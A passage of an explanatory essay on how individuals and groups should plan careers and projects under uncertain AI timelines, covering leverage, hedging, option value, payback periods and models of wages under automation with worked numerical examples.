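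Delaney finds it hard to say how these considerations balance, but he thinks the case for early dates is a bit stronger. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He calls this very simplistic, because in theory one should weigh an action's effects across every date.

Preventing a disaster is also worth more when the future it saves is a good one. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date. Very early automation raises the risk that a handful of people seize control, and very late automation gives authoritarian states more influence. So a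 researcher who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced people who can start at once plausibly clear that bar. They are less convinced about funders, because a short deadline leaves little time to hire and train the people the money would pay for. For work on making a future without takeover go better, they tentatively favour the 2045 date. They say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the 30–50% deserves little trust. Their distinction between kinds of work is more reliable, because a shortage of time constrains a large budget more than it constrains an expert who is ready to start. The single leverage figure per regime in the table above ignores this distinction and is therefore a simplification.

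### Influence grows while leverage falls

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies this to the length of a career, using three scenarios. In the shortest, the AI companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the longest, current methods stop producing improvements, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

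Many people should aim at a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario, because a young person's ability to help rises over time, even though leverage falls as more people take up the problem. Todd notes that a student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, and that someone who has spent ten years rising through government can do "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more" than a fresh graduate. Todd is responding to the argument that everyone should act as if the shortest scenario were true, since it is the most dangerous and the world is least prepared for it.

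Todd puts the best year where the two curves cross. But the crossing point depends on the units, so multiplying the two curves is safer. In this invented example, leverage falls by 20% a year and every date is equally likely.

| Years until the decisive period | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Newcomer's ability | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
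| Newcomer's ability × leverage | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Official's ability | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Official's ability × leverage | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The product of the newcomer's ability and leverage peaks at around four years. After that, leverage falls by a larger percentage each year than her ability grows. For the official, the product is highest at the start. Todd likewise advises established people to focus on the shortest scenario if they can't add much more to their skills and standing, and younger people to lean towards the middle one.

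His factor of 10 to 100 was an off-the-cuff remark in an interview, and it compares a graduate with someone whose government career went better than most. If one entrant in ten reached an influential post and had 50 times a graduate's effect there, while the rest stayed where they began, the average effect would be about six times a graduate's. A newcomer should plan on something like that average, which is still large.

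The same reasoning can count against training. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay in a newsletter from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028. The degree makes the student 40% more effective each year from 2029 until 2036, when it stops mattering. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would tie, because seven ordinary years of work without the degree equal five years worth 1.4 each with it.

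The essay then replaces the single date with a spread of dates for when the most important decisions about AI will happen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. On these figures, the degree loses her the first 15 points but gains her 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so it is the better choice. Finally, the essay multiplies each period's share by its leverage, set at 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and a third after that. When the results are rescaled to total 100, the loss rises to about 44 points while the gain stays near 17, which makes the degree much the worse choice.

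The author concedes that these multipliers may be totally wrong, because they crudely reuse an internal survey about a slightly different question. But on the essay's other assumptions, any multiplier above 1.2 before 2029, not just 3, is enough to reverse the verdict. The size of the benefit matters just as much. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. The essay's student and the newcomer in the first table can both be right, because two years of study would bring the student a modest 40% gain and the newcomer a threefold one.

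### "Nothing I do will matter then"

People choosing for their own sake have no reason to weight regimes by leverage. Their payoffs already include how each option leaves them, so weighting by leverage would count the same difference twice. Some regimes still matter more than others, because only differences between options affect the choice. Steady progress dropped out of the comparison between transferable skills and the AI bet because the two options had the same payoff under it.

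In her summary of Todd's interview, Qureshi (2026) lists a common worry that there is no reason to follow career advice if the job market is about to collapse. One answer is to plan for the futures in which the choice still matters. If acceleration would leave someone equally well or badly off whatever she chose, it adds the same amount to every option's expected value, so she can ignore it when choosing. Cotton-Barratt similarly left out the possibility that AI would not arrive for seventy years, because present safety work probably matters less in that case.

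The logic is sound for expected value. It also holds for minimax regret, because a regime where all options tie creates no regret, and for a fixed floor, because all the options pass or all fail in that regime. It fails for maximin if the shared outcome is the worst one, because every option then has the same worst payoff and the rule cannot rank them.

The options may not really tie under acceleration, however. The bookkeeper from the first section scored her expensive course 8, 5 and 1 for stalled, continued and accelerated progress, and staying in her job 5, 5 and 4. At probabilities of 20/50/30, the course leads by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points if she ignores acceleration. But she scored staying 3 points higher under acceleration, because she would keep her savings. That adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points in favor of staying, which reverses the choice, as would any gap above 2 points. She can ignore acceleration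 only if her savings would make very little difference to her there.

She might reply that in most versions of acceleration they wouldn't. Suppose acceleration has three equally likely outcomes: a catastrophe that kills everyone, a world that provides generously for everyone, and a world where people live on what they own. Staying might then be better by 0 points in each of the first two and by 9 in the third. The average is still 3, so acceleration counts for as much as before, even though her choice makes no difference in two of the three cases. She can drop those two from the comparison, but not the third.

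Wages might also stay high for years after AGI, which is another reason not to write off that future. Qureshi reports a model from Epoch AI in which human wages rise tenfold after full AGI and crash only years later, when firms have fully put the technology to use. If 1% of tasks stayed with people, wages might keep rising indefinitely. These are model results and could be badly wrong. But if they are right, a person's job and savings during the years of high wages would matter a great deal.

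### A hedge for the field can be a bet for one person

In the Forethought essay that gives his own broad forecast, Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, since experts consider that outcome credible too. No eruption is the most likely outcome, at 80%, but planning only for that is a terrible choice. Ord argues that, in the same way, treating the most probable period for AI's arrival as certain leaves people unprepared if it comes early and wastes the opportunities they would have if it comes late.

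He recommends hedging against early transformative AI, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant. Betting on it means committing so much that you do badly overall if it comes late. The same project can be a hedge or a bet, depending on what other work is under way. If a government's other plans all assume slow change, a small team preparing for AI in 2028 is a hedge. In a field where nearly everyone is already planning for that date, another such team adds to a bet, and a project that becomes useful in 2040 would be the hedge.

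Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the value of one more person working on a regime is the regime's probability times the value of success there, divided by the share of people already working on it. A group divides its effort best when this value is equal across regimes, so each regime's share should be proportional to its probability times the value of success. In the invented example below, success is worth twice as much under acceleration.

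| | Probability | Value of success | Best share | Share now | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 20% | 1 | 15% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Steady progress | 50% | 1 | 38% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Acceleration | 30% | 2 | 46% | 10% | 6.0 |

The group as a whole should hedge, with 46% of its people preparing for a regime that has a 30% chance. But the next person to join does the most good by working only on acceleration. The extra value of working on a neglected regime shrinks as more people work on it. If every newcomer chooses acceleration, one more person would do as much good by working on a plateau once acceleration's share reaches 40%. If the group overshot to 80%, with 15% on steady progress and 5% on a plateau, one more person would achieve about five times as much on a plateau as on acceleration.

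Little is known about how the field actually divides its effort. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He thinks professionals already working on AI's effects hedge strongly and may have slipped into betting, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see the whole portfolio. According to the Multiplier essay, the field's present division is probably not far from what the leverage-weighted numbers imply. Settling this would require a count of who is working towards which date, which Delaney says would be interesting.

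A group can hold up in every regime even if few of its members' plans would, because different members can prepare for different scenarios. Delaney would have key officials and staff at leading AI companies focus on AI arriving very early, and high-school students focus on later dates, even if they all hold the same forecast. Cotton-Barratt likewise preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a search for one strategy that handles early and late AI equally well.

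The specialists also affect one another's prospects, which the formula ignores. MacAskill and Taylor expect that researchers who take up urgent problems could move to other ones if AI comes later, so less would be lost by having aimed too early. But Ord fears that if people loudly warn of a transformation and years pass without it, the public may regard their ideas as discredited just when they are needed. He therefore advises against statements that would look foolish if AI arrived late.

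A specialist also takes a financial risk that the group doesn't. If she spends five years preparing for an acceleration that never comes, colleagues who prepared for steady progress may still achieve the group's aims, but their success won't cover her living expenses. She can reasonably choose work for the future where it would make the most difference, while saving enough to support herself in any of them.

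## When should one commit, wait or go step by step?

The workers in the earlier examples chose once, based on what they knew then. But people can often delay a choice, or make part of it now and the rest later. Whether that is wise depends on what they would learn in the meantime and what they would lose by waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker is considering a training course that costs 4 and returns 10, unless AI progress accelerates and makes the skill worthless. She puts the chance of acceleration at 30%. If she starts a year late, the course returns only 8, because she has less time to use the skill.

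| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.7 × 10 − 4 | 3.0 |
| Wait a year, learn the regime, then decide | 0.7 × (8 − 4) | 2.8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then train | 0.7 × 8 − 4 | 1.6 |
| Pay 1 for a first stage, then 3 more only if acceleration isn't coming | 0.7 × (10 − 3) − 1 | 3.9 |

If she waits for the news before committing, she loses 2 points in the 70% of cases where the skill is worth learning, or 1.4 on average. She also saves 4 points of fees in the other 30%, or 1.2 on average. So she should start now, though only by a small margin. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that an investment that can't be undone should go ahead only when the loss from deferring it is greater than the value of the information gained by waiting. If *a* is the probability of acceleration, she loses an average of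 2 × (1 − *a*) points by waiting and saves an average of 4*a*. The two are equal when *a* is one third, and above that she should wait.

### What an irreversible choice gives up

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this version of the idea in 1974, for wild land that could never be restored once developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring motorway around Paris that would run through public forests. In both cases the planners would learn more about the value of the land later, but the knowledge would be useless if they had already built on it.

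*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the uncertainty is resolved at the start of the second. *B*(0) and *B*(1) are the second-period benefits of preserving and of developing land. Someone who keeps the land intact and then chooses with full knowledge expects E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}]. If they instead settle the second-period choice in advance, using averages, they expect max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}. The first value can never be smaller than the second, because a person who receives news can always ignore it. The difference is the option value, which for the worker is 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2.

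Even an analyst who isn't averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes makes a mistake if she bases her calculation on the average future, because she ignores her ability to respond to what actually happens. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have made this mistake.

Permanently ruling out an option is also a commitment. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an invented example of a forest whose value is still unknown. Committing to preserve it forever yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now, and clearing it later if it proves ordinary, still yields 320 in the first case but raises the second to 140. The worker faces a similar choice if she considers ruling out training because AI might make it pointless. Never training is worth 0, while waiting to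 find out is worth 2.8.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that may build a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up that right, so its value counts as a cost of building. For the worker, the course returns 7 on average and costs 4 in fees. Starting now also gives up the chance to wait, which is worth 2.8, so the net gain from starting now is 0.2.

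The two literatures can give different figures for the same choice. Arrow and Fisher's figure of 1.2 is the value that learning adds if she waits. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much being allowed to postpone adds to the value of the whole opportunity. At a 30% chance of acceleration it adds nothing, because she would start at once anyway. Fisher argued that the two concepts are formally equivalent, but the OECD chapter cites a later proof that they are distinct, though related. For her decision, what matters is whether counting the option to wait changes the plan. Under the simple rule that any project with benefits above its costs is worth doing, she would train at once unless acceleration were at least 60% likely. Once she counts the option to wait, that threshold drops to one third.

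The importance of the option to wait varies a lot outside invented examples. In the simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the option was worth a significant amount under quite ordinary assumptions. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity fitted option theory well and didn't fit the plain rule. But that is evidence about how mining companies behave, and they have good price data and can hire analysts. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option to wait justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of a year's chance to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Someone choosing a course should probably spend more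 time checking the 10 and the 4 than refining the option value.

### What the waiting has to teach

The worker's 2.8 rests on the generous assumption that after a year she knows which regime is coming. Suppose the year's news is right about the coming regime with probability *r*, whichever regime it is, and that she follows it. Waiting is then worth 4*r* − 1.2. If the news is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.0, one point less than committing now. At 70% it is worth 1.6, the same as waiting and learning nothing.

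Recent experience suggests that a year's news about AI can be a poor guide. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. Opinion was swinging back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Someone waiting for the experts to settle the matter would have heard one answer and then the opposite.

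Toby Ord gives a stronger warning in his Forethought essay. He thinks it very unlikely that the uncertainty will lift before the events arrive, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. A government that waits for the experts to agree has in effect already chosen a knee-jerk response. If he is right, the table row with the value 1.6 applies to most waiting. He may be too pessimistic about smaller questions, though. A worker needs to know whether employers in her field will still be paying for a skill in a few years, not when transformative AI will arrive. Job advertisements might give her some evidence about future demand for the skill (later sections deal with signposts, the measures one can watch).

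The value of waiting also depends on whether information arrives without any action. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the original argument assumed "independent learning", where information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. People outside AI companies mostly learn about AI capability this way, but learning about oneself usually requires trying things. Someone who wonders whether she would be good at nursing won't find out by waiting a year, but she could learn a great deal from a few weeks on a ward.

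Delay can be irreversible as well. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, money spent on controlling emissions can't be recovered if the danger proves small, but the warming that happens during a delay may be permanent too. A worker who waits loses a year of higher pay and perhaps her place on the course. If a legislature waits, the companies it meant to regulate may become too powerful to regulate easily. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour waiting. One has to compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

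### Splitting a commitment, or buying a way out

Going step by step has the highest expected value in the table, 3.9, because the worker loses no time if the skill proves valuable and loses only 1 if it doesn't. It also does well under decision rules that ignore probabilities. Her worst outcome is −4 if she commits, 0 if she waits and −1 if she goes step by step, so waiting is best under maximin. Her largest regret is 4 if she commits, 2 if she waits and 1 if she goes step by step, so going step by step is best under minimax regret.

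The advantage of going in stages depends partly on when she pays. If she had to pay 3 at the start and 1 later, going in stages would be worth only 3.3, because she would have spent most of the money before she learnt anything. Many courses also charge extra for flexibility, which can cancel the advantage. If the introductory stage cost 1.9 and the rest still cost 3, going in stages would be worth 3.0, the same as signing up for the whole course.

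The news between the stages also has to be reliable. Once she has paid the first 1, finishing costs 3 and may return 10, so only strong evidence of acceleration would make stopping sensible. With the news model used above, she should stop only if such news is right more than about 85% of the time. If it is less reliable, she should finish the course whatever she hears, and splitting it gains her nothing, though it also costs her nothing extra if the total price is the same.

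A first stage is much more attractive if it is useful by itself. Suppose the introductory part gives her something worth 0.5 even if she stops there. That adds 0.15 to the plan's expected value, since she stops in 30% of cases, and more if illness or boredom might also make her stop. Three short courses that each award a certificate are more useful in this way than a bachelor's degree that someone abandons in the second year.

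Refunds serve the same purpose as stages. If the college gave back 3 of the 4 when acceleration arrived, committing now would also be worth 3.9. A full refund would raise it to 4.2, and starting at once would then be better than waiting unless acceleration were certain. This agrees with the general result in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that uncertainty doesn't affect timing when an investment is fully reversible. Few colleges offer such refunds, but people can often get part of the effect in other ways. An employee may be able to take unpaid leave and keep her old job open, and a tenant can ask for a break clause. To someone who cares about averages, the right to recover 3 is worth at most 0.9 if there is a 30% chance of needing it.

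### Projects with a deadline nobody knows

Payback time is how long a choice takes to return what it cost. It matters here because acceleration, or transformative AI in any regime, may cut off the returns. Take the starkest case, a project that delivers its whole benefit *t* years from now and is useless if transformative AI comes first. If *V* is what it would be worth without that danger, and *T* is the time until transformative AI, its expected value is

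*V* × *P*(*T* > *t*)

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write and print it, and wait the year or more before it has much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it, and it is a better choice than a project that has immediate benefits if its value before this discount is more than 1.25 times as high. He had worried that AGI was too close when he began *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, and later thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he put too much weight on that worry.

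The discount is larger for people who expect AI sooner. Ord reports Daniel Kokotajlo's odds for each US presidential term, which imply the following.

| Project pays off by the end of | Share of value kept | Advantage needed over an immediate project |
|---|---|---|
| this term (January 2029) | 72% | 1.4 times |
| the next term (January 2033) | 37% | 2.7 times |
| the term after that (January 2037) | 24% | 4.2 times |

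On these odds, Ord's five-year book would keep between 37% and 72% of its value. Even a 63% loss wouldn't change the choice if a person's best project is several times better than the runner-up, as it often is. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to early AI and still easily be the best choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

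He thinks people working on the AI transition probably underrate work that takes five years or more. His examples are founding a research field, organisation or company, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research or a PhD, making a major career change, rising through government or another large institution, and training promising students. In the interview he added international treaties, alternatives to current AI safety methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for people.

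Ord bases part of his case for slow work on his own experience. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago he didn't understand what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples show that slow work can achieve an enormous amount, but both are successes, and a founder deciding today should use the average result for everyone who tried, including those whose organisations closed after two years. A 10% chance of doing 20 times as much good gives an expected multiplier of 2, which easily outweighs Ord's discount but not Kokotajlo's for work that produces results only by 2033.

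The simple formula leaves out the present neglect of AI safety and governance, which Ord notes sometimes raises the value of direct work now by more than the risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a slow project. It also leaves out a point in favour of slow work, some of which keeps part of its value after transformative AI arrives or brings some benefit before its full payback time. For example, if a student takes a two-year course and needs another four years to earn back the fees, the payback time is six years, but if her skill lost its value at the end of year five, she would already have earned back three-quarters of them. She should also base her estimate on the chance that her own skill stays valuable, since software could automate her occupation long before anything Ord would call transformative.

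### Should urgent work come first?

One simple argument is that everyone should do the urgent work first and leave slow projects for later. If transformative AI comes soon, the work that prepares for it has to happen immediately, and if it comes late, there will still be time for the slow projects. This builds on Delaney's point, which he lists under option value, that switching from urgent work to slower plans is easier than the reverse.

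The argument is correct for any slow work that loses nothing by starting late, but Delaney himself notes that some plans, such as building a community, need years of sequential work and "cannot be speedrun at the end". MacAskill and Mia Taylor make the same reply in their Forethought note. Their examples are reaching students who are still at school, backing candidates for junior offices who may hold senior ones later, and helping an AI safety community to develop in China. Doubling the budget in 2034 would not replace the years of experience that a politician backed earlier would have gained by then.

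When work compounds, one can estimate how much is lost by postponing it. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community that starts five years late is 38–67% smaller on any later date than if it had started on time. That is a bigger loss than the 20% by which Ord discounts the value of his book for the risk of early AI.

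Whether to do urgent work first depends on how useful it would be and how much the slow work would lose by waiting. In an invented example, AI has a 20% chance of coming early. Slow work is worth 10 if it starts now and AI comes late, 4 if it starts in five years and AI comes late, and nothing if AI comes early. Urgent work is worth *u* if AI comes early and nothing otherwise. Doing the urgent work first is worth 0.2*u* + 3.2, against 8 for starting the slow work now, so it wins only if *u* is above 24. A person would need to be more than 2.4 times as useful in the early case as the slow work would be at its best. Many people might be, since their leverage could differ greatly between the two cases. Others, such as a student with no contacts in government or AI companies, probably aren't. If the slow work lost nothing by waiting, the urgent work would win at any positive *u*, so the argument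 for doing it first sounds convincing when that loss is overlooked.

A group can do both urgent and compounding work. Compounding work usually starts small and can't absorb many people in its first years, so a few people can begin it while most of their colleagues handle what is urgent.

Fear of regret may also distort these choices. Ord says people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete, but he regards that feeling as different from having chosen wrongly. He is right about someone trying to do good on average, but less clearly right about a worker paying her own fees. She may have no later chance to make up for a bad bet, and losing her savings would hurt even if her decision was sound.

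### What to start now and what to keep short

The strongest candidates for an immediate start are cheap preparations that would be needed at short notice and slow work that can't make up for a late start. Ord's example of a town beside a volcano includes both. An eruption within a year would leave no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. If the eruption is ten years away, earthworks could save the town, but only if someone starts building them well before the volcano begins to smoke. The town can commit to the earthworks in stages by paying for a survey first.

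Slow work started now should depend as little as possible on the details of the present. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on, and today's leading AI companies may no longer lead, perhaps because a bubble burst. A research field or a network of trained people could survive those changes. A five-year campaign built around one minister or one company's product is much more fragile, and its organisers should either plan to get results within a year or two or not run it.

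Large personal commitments that acceleration would ruin need different treatment. If two courses lead to similar work, the shorter one has an advantage beyond its lower fees, since each extra year before payback is another year in which something can go wrong. If only a long course will do, a good choice is one with a useful stopping point or a way to recover some of the cost. If neither exists, the decision is an all-or-nothing bet, and committing should be well ahead of waiting at the chooser's own odds before she signs. The worker's lead of 0.2 for committing is too small, because raising the probability of acceleration by three or four percentage points would erase it.

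Waiting makes sense when a particular piece of news is due by a known date, would change the decision, and waiting for it would do little harm. An employer's announcement next month about which offices it will keep is one example. Anyone waiting for less definite news should still set a date for deciding. Otherwise she may spend several years on the plan worth 1.6 while believing she is on the one worth 2.8.

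## How does automation change what a skill is worth?

Automation changes the value of most skills by degrees, and sometimes increases it. Economists usually explain this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over while leaving the rest. The worker deciding whether to take a training course instead assumed that her new skill would keep its full value unless AI progress accelerated and made it worthless.

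In an invented example, a bookkeeper spends a third of her hours entering transactions and the rest checking odd items and advising clients. If software takes over the data entry at almost no cost, nobody will pay her to do it any more. But clients still need the checking and advice, which become bottleneck tasks, meaning work that AI cannot yet do and that limits the output of everything around it. Her time for these tasks now limits how many clients she can serve. Each client takes two-thirds as much of her time as before, so an hour of her work serves 1.5 times as many.

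### Who gains from the saved hours

Her gain or loss depends on how much more bookkeeping people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Suppose labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price falls by a third and sales grow by a factor of 1.5ᵉ. Each sale takes 1/1.5 of the old hours, so total hours of human work change by a factor of

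1.5ᵉ ÷ 1.5 = 1.5ᵉ⁻¹

For any other share of the hours, 1.5 becomes 1 ÷ (1 − share). Starting from 100 hours, this gives:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Output per human hour | Hours left, elasticity 0.5 | Hours left, elasticity 1 | Hours left, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 82 | 100 | 150 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 58 | 100 | 300 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All | no human hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

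When AI takes a third of the hours, human work falls by 18% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and grows by 50% if it is 2. Under full automation, human work falls to zero at any elasticity, because extra sales no longer require anyone's time.

The 1,000 is unrealistic because clients would have to buy 100 times as much bookkeeping, and demand usually stops growing well before that. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* contrasts tax returns, which people file once a year however cheap they become, with taxi rides, which people took far more often once apps made them cheaper. The other assumptions also matter. If AI costs a quarter as much as the hours it replaces, the price falls by only 25%, and at an elasticity of 2 human work grows by 19% instead of 50%. If firms face little competition and keep the saving as profit, sales don't grow and a third of the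 human work disappears.

The calculation lets the number of bookkeepers adjust while their pay stays the same. In the short run, the number is often fixed and pay adjusts instead, because training takes time. Hourly pay then changes by a factor of 1.5 to the power of (1 − 1/*e*), where *e* is the elasticity. It rises by 22% at an elasticity of 2 and falls by a third at 0.5. Higher pay attracts newcomers, so the rise lasts longest for skills that other people are slow to learn.

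A skill's value also depends on which tasks are automated. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automating the easy parts of a job can leave fewer but better-paid workers, while automating the expert parts can lower pay by letting more people do the job. Taxi driving is an example of the second case. According to 80,000 Hours, ride-sharing apps made the job easier to enter, cut drivers' wages by about 20% and tripled the number of drivers.

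### Bank tellers and radiologists

Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that grew while machines took over part of it. As cash machines spread in the United States, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened many more. Tellers spent more of their time talking to customers, and their total number grew for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then declined, probably because online banking replaced much more of the job.

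At 13 tellers per branch, banks needed 62% more branches just to employ as many tellers as before, and cash machines probably don't explain all of that expansion. The United States also relaxed its limits on interstate branching in the 1990s, which gave banks another reason to expand. The case shows that an occupation can grow while machines take over a central task, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth the machines caused.

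The rise and fall can happen even if machines never take over the whole job. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 2 until AI has taken a third of the original work, and 0.5 after that because customers have most of what they want. Human hours rise from 100 to 150 in the first stage, then fall to 106 when AI has taken two-thirds of the original work and to 58 when it has taken 90%. Someone who joined the occupation during the first stage would have had good evidence that automation was helping the occupation.

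Radiologists may still be in that first stage. 80,000 Hours reports that their numbers have grown, despite predictions that AI would soon replace them. This is probably because routine image analysis is a small part of a job that also involves talking to patients, conferring with other specialists and handling unusual cases. If AI took over a fifth of their hours, the formula gives a fall of 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and a rise of 25% at 2. Ordinary growth in demand for scans could easily hide an 11% fall, so rising employment is weak evidence that AI has helped radiologists. It is even weaker evidence about what will happen if AI learns to handle the unusual cases.

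### Why the last 1% matters so much

In the Epoch AI model that Qureshi mentioned, wages across the whole economy eventually crash if AI can do every task, much as the hours in the table drop from 1,000 to none. They don't crash if 1% of tasks still need people. Epoch AI explains the model in *GATE* (2025). Spending on chips and research produces computing power, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. These workers, people and capital produce output, some of which pays for more AI. In the run that 80,000 Hours describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Wages climb until about 2037 and then crash to zero.

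A much simpler economy, with invented numbers, has the same feature. Each unit of output requires 100 tasks, and each task takes a hundredth of an hour, so a person makes one unit an hour. AI then learns 99 of the tasks and does them for almost nothing. If everyone moves to the remaining task, an hour of human work completes 100 units. Human time is now the only scarce input, so employers competing for it bid the wage up towards 100 units an hour. Then AI learns the last task, and the computing power that replaces an hour of human work costs 5 units. No employer will pay a person more than 5 units an hour, and the wage falls further as computing gets cheaper.

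In this economy the wage can't rise above 100, because every unit of output needs a hundredth of an hour of human work. It could keep rising if more of the automated tasks could partly make up for less of the human one. 80,000 Hours is inconsistent on this point, describing wages in the 99% case as rising indefinitely in the text but levelling off at a high value in the chart description.

High wages for everyone also depend on displaced workers being able to move to other work. Epoch AI modelled two extremes, one in which they switch smoothly to the tasks that remain and another in which they leave the labour force permanently. A 55-year-old translator is somewhere between the two, and a high average wage doesn't help her much if she can't get one of the remaining jobs. The model's list of tasks is also fixed, although new kinds of work could appear. Its baseline has a single planner who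 foresees the whole path and invests for the general good. These simplifications make 2037 too unreliable a date to plan around.

The 1% must also be work that people do. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises research by Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption limit innovation even when AI intelligence is unlimited. Such limits could slow the whole economy without raising wages much. For example, a two-year drug trial delays sales, but most of the delay is waiting, which nobody is paid to do.

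### Wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asked where wages settle once AI can do all work with enough computing power and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes essential work, which has to expand if output is to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably essential, while fine dining and the performing arts may be accessory. (His own name for essential work is "bottleneck work", but it includes work that AI can do.)

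AI eventually does all the essential work. People may work alongside it or keep accessory jobs that aren't worth the computing power. In both cases there is a ceiling on pay:

wage of skill *s* ≤ *A* × *C*(*s*)

*C*(*s*) is the computing power needed to replace an hour of the most computationally demanding work that people with the skill can do, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. People who do work that AI also does earn exactly *A* × *C*(*s*) per hour, and those left with accessory work earn less.

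In Restrepo's model, wages settle at a positive level because he assumes that both *A* and *C*(*s*) do. If better algorithms kept reducing *C*(*s*) and nothing offset that, the ceiling on wages would keep falling. He also concludes that total wages end up higher than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there, so in an efficient economy their total wages must be at least as high. He acknowledges that this argument fails if AI and people both need some resource in limited supply. Land and energy are plausible examples. Because the result is about total wages, a surgeon's pay could still fall while a carer's rises.

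Workers get a shrinking share of income even when their wages rise. If all human work is worth 1 and computing produces 1, workers receive half of total income. If computing later produces 99, workers receive 1%, even though their wages haven't changed.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that automation starts with the simplest. If people can do tasks of unlimited complexity, and enough of those tasks exist, wages may rise for ever. If human ability has an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation spreads faster than the economy builds up capital, because displaced workers make labour abundant relative to capital.

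The difference comes largely from the models' assumptions about scarcity. Restrepo's reassuring result about total wages compares the economy before AGI with a distant future in which computing power is plentiful. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can remain scarce during the transition. The transition years matter more than the distant future to someone with fifteen years left to work, and neither model shows that her wages would rise during them.

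### What has happened to young workers

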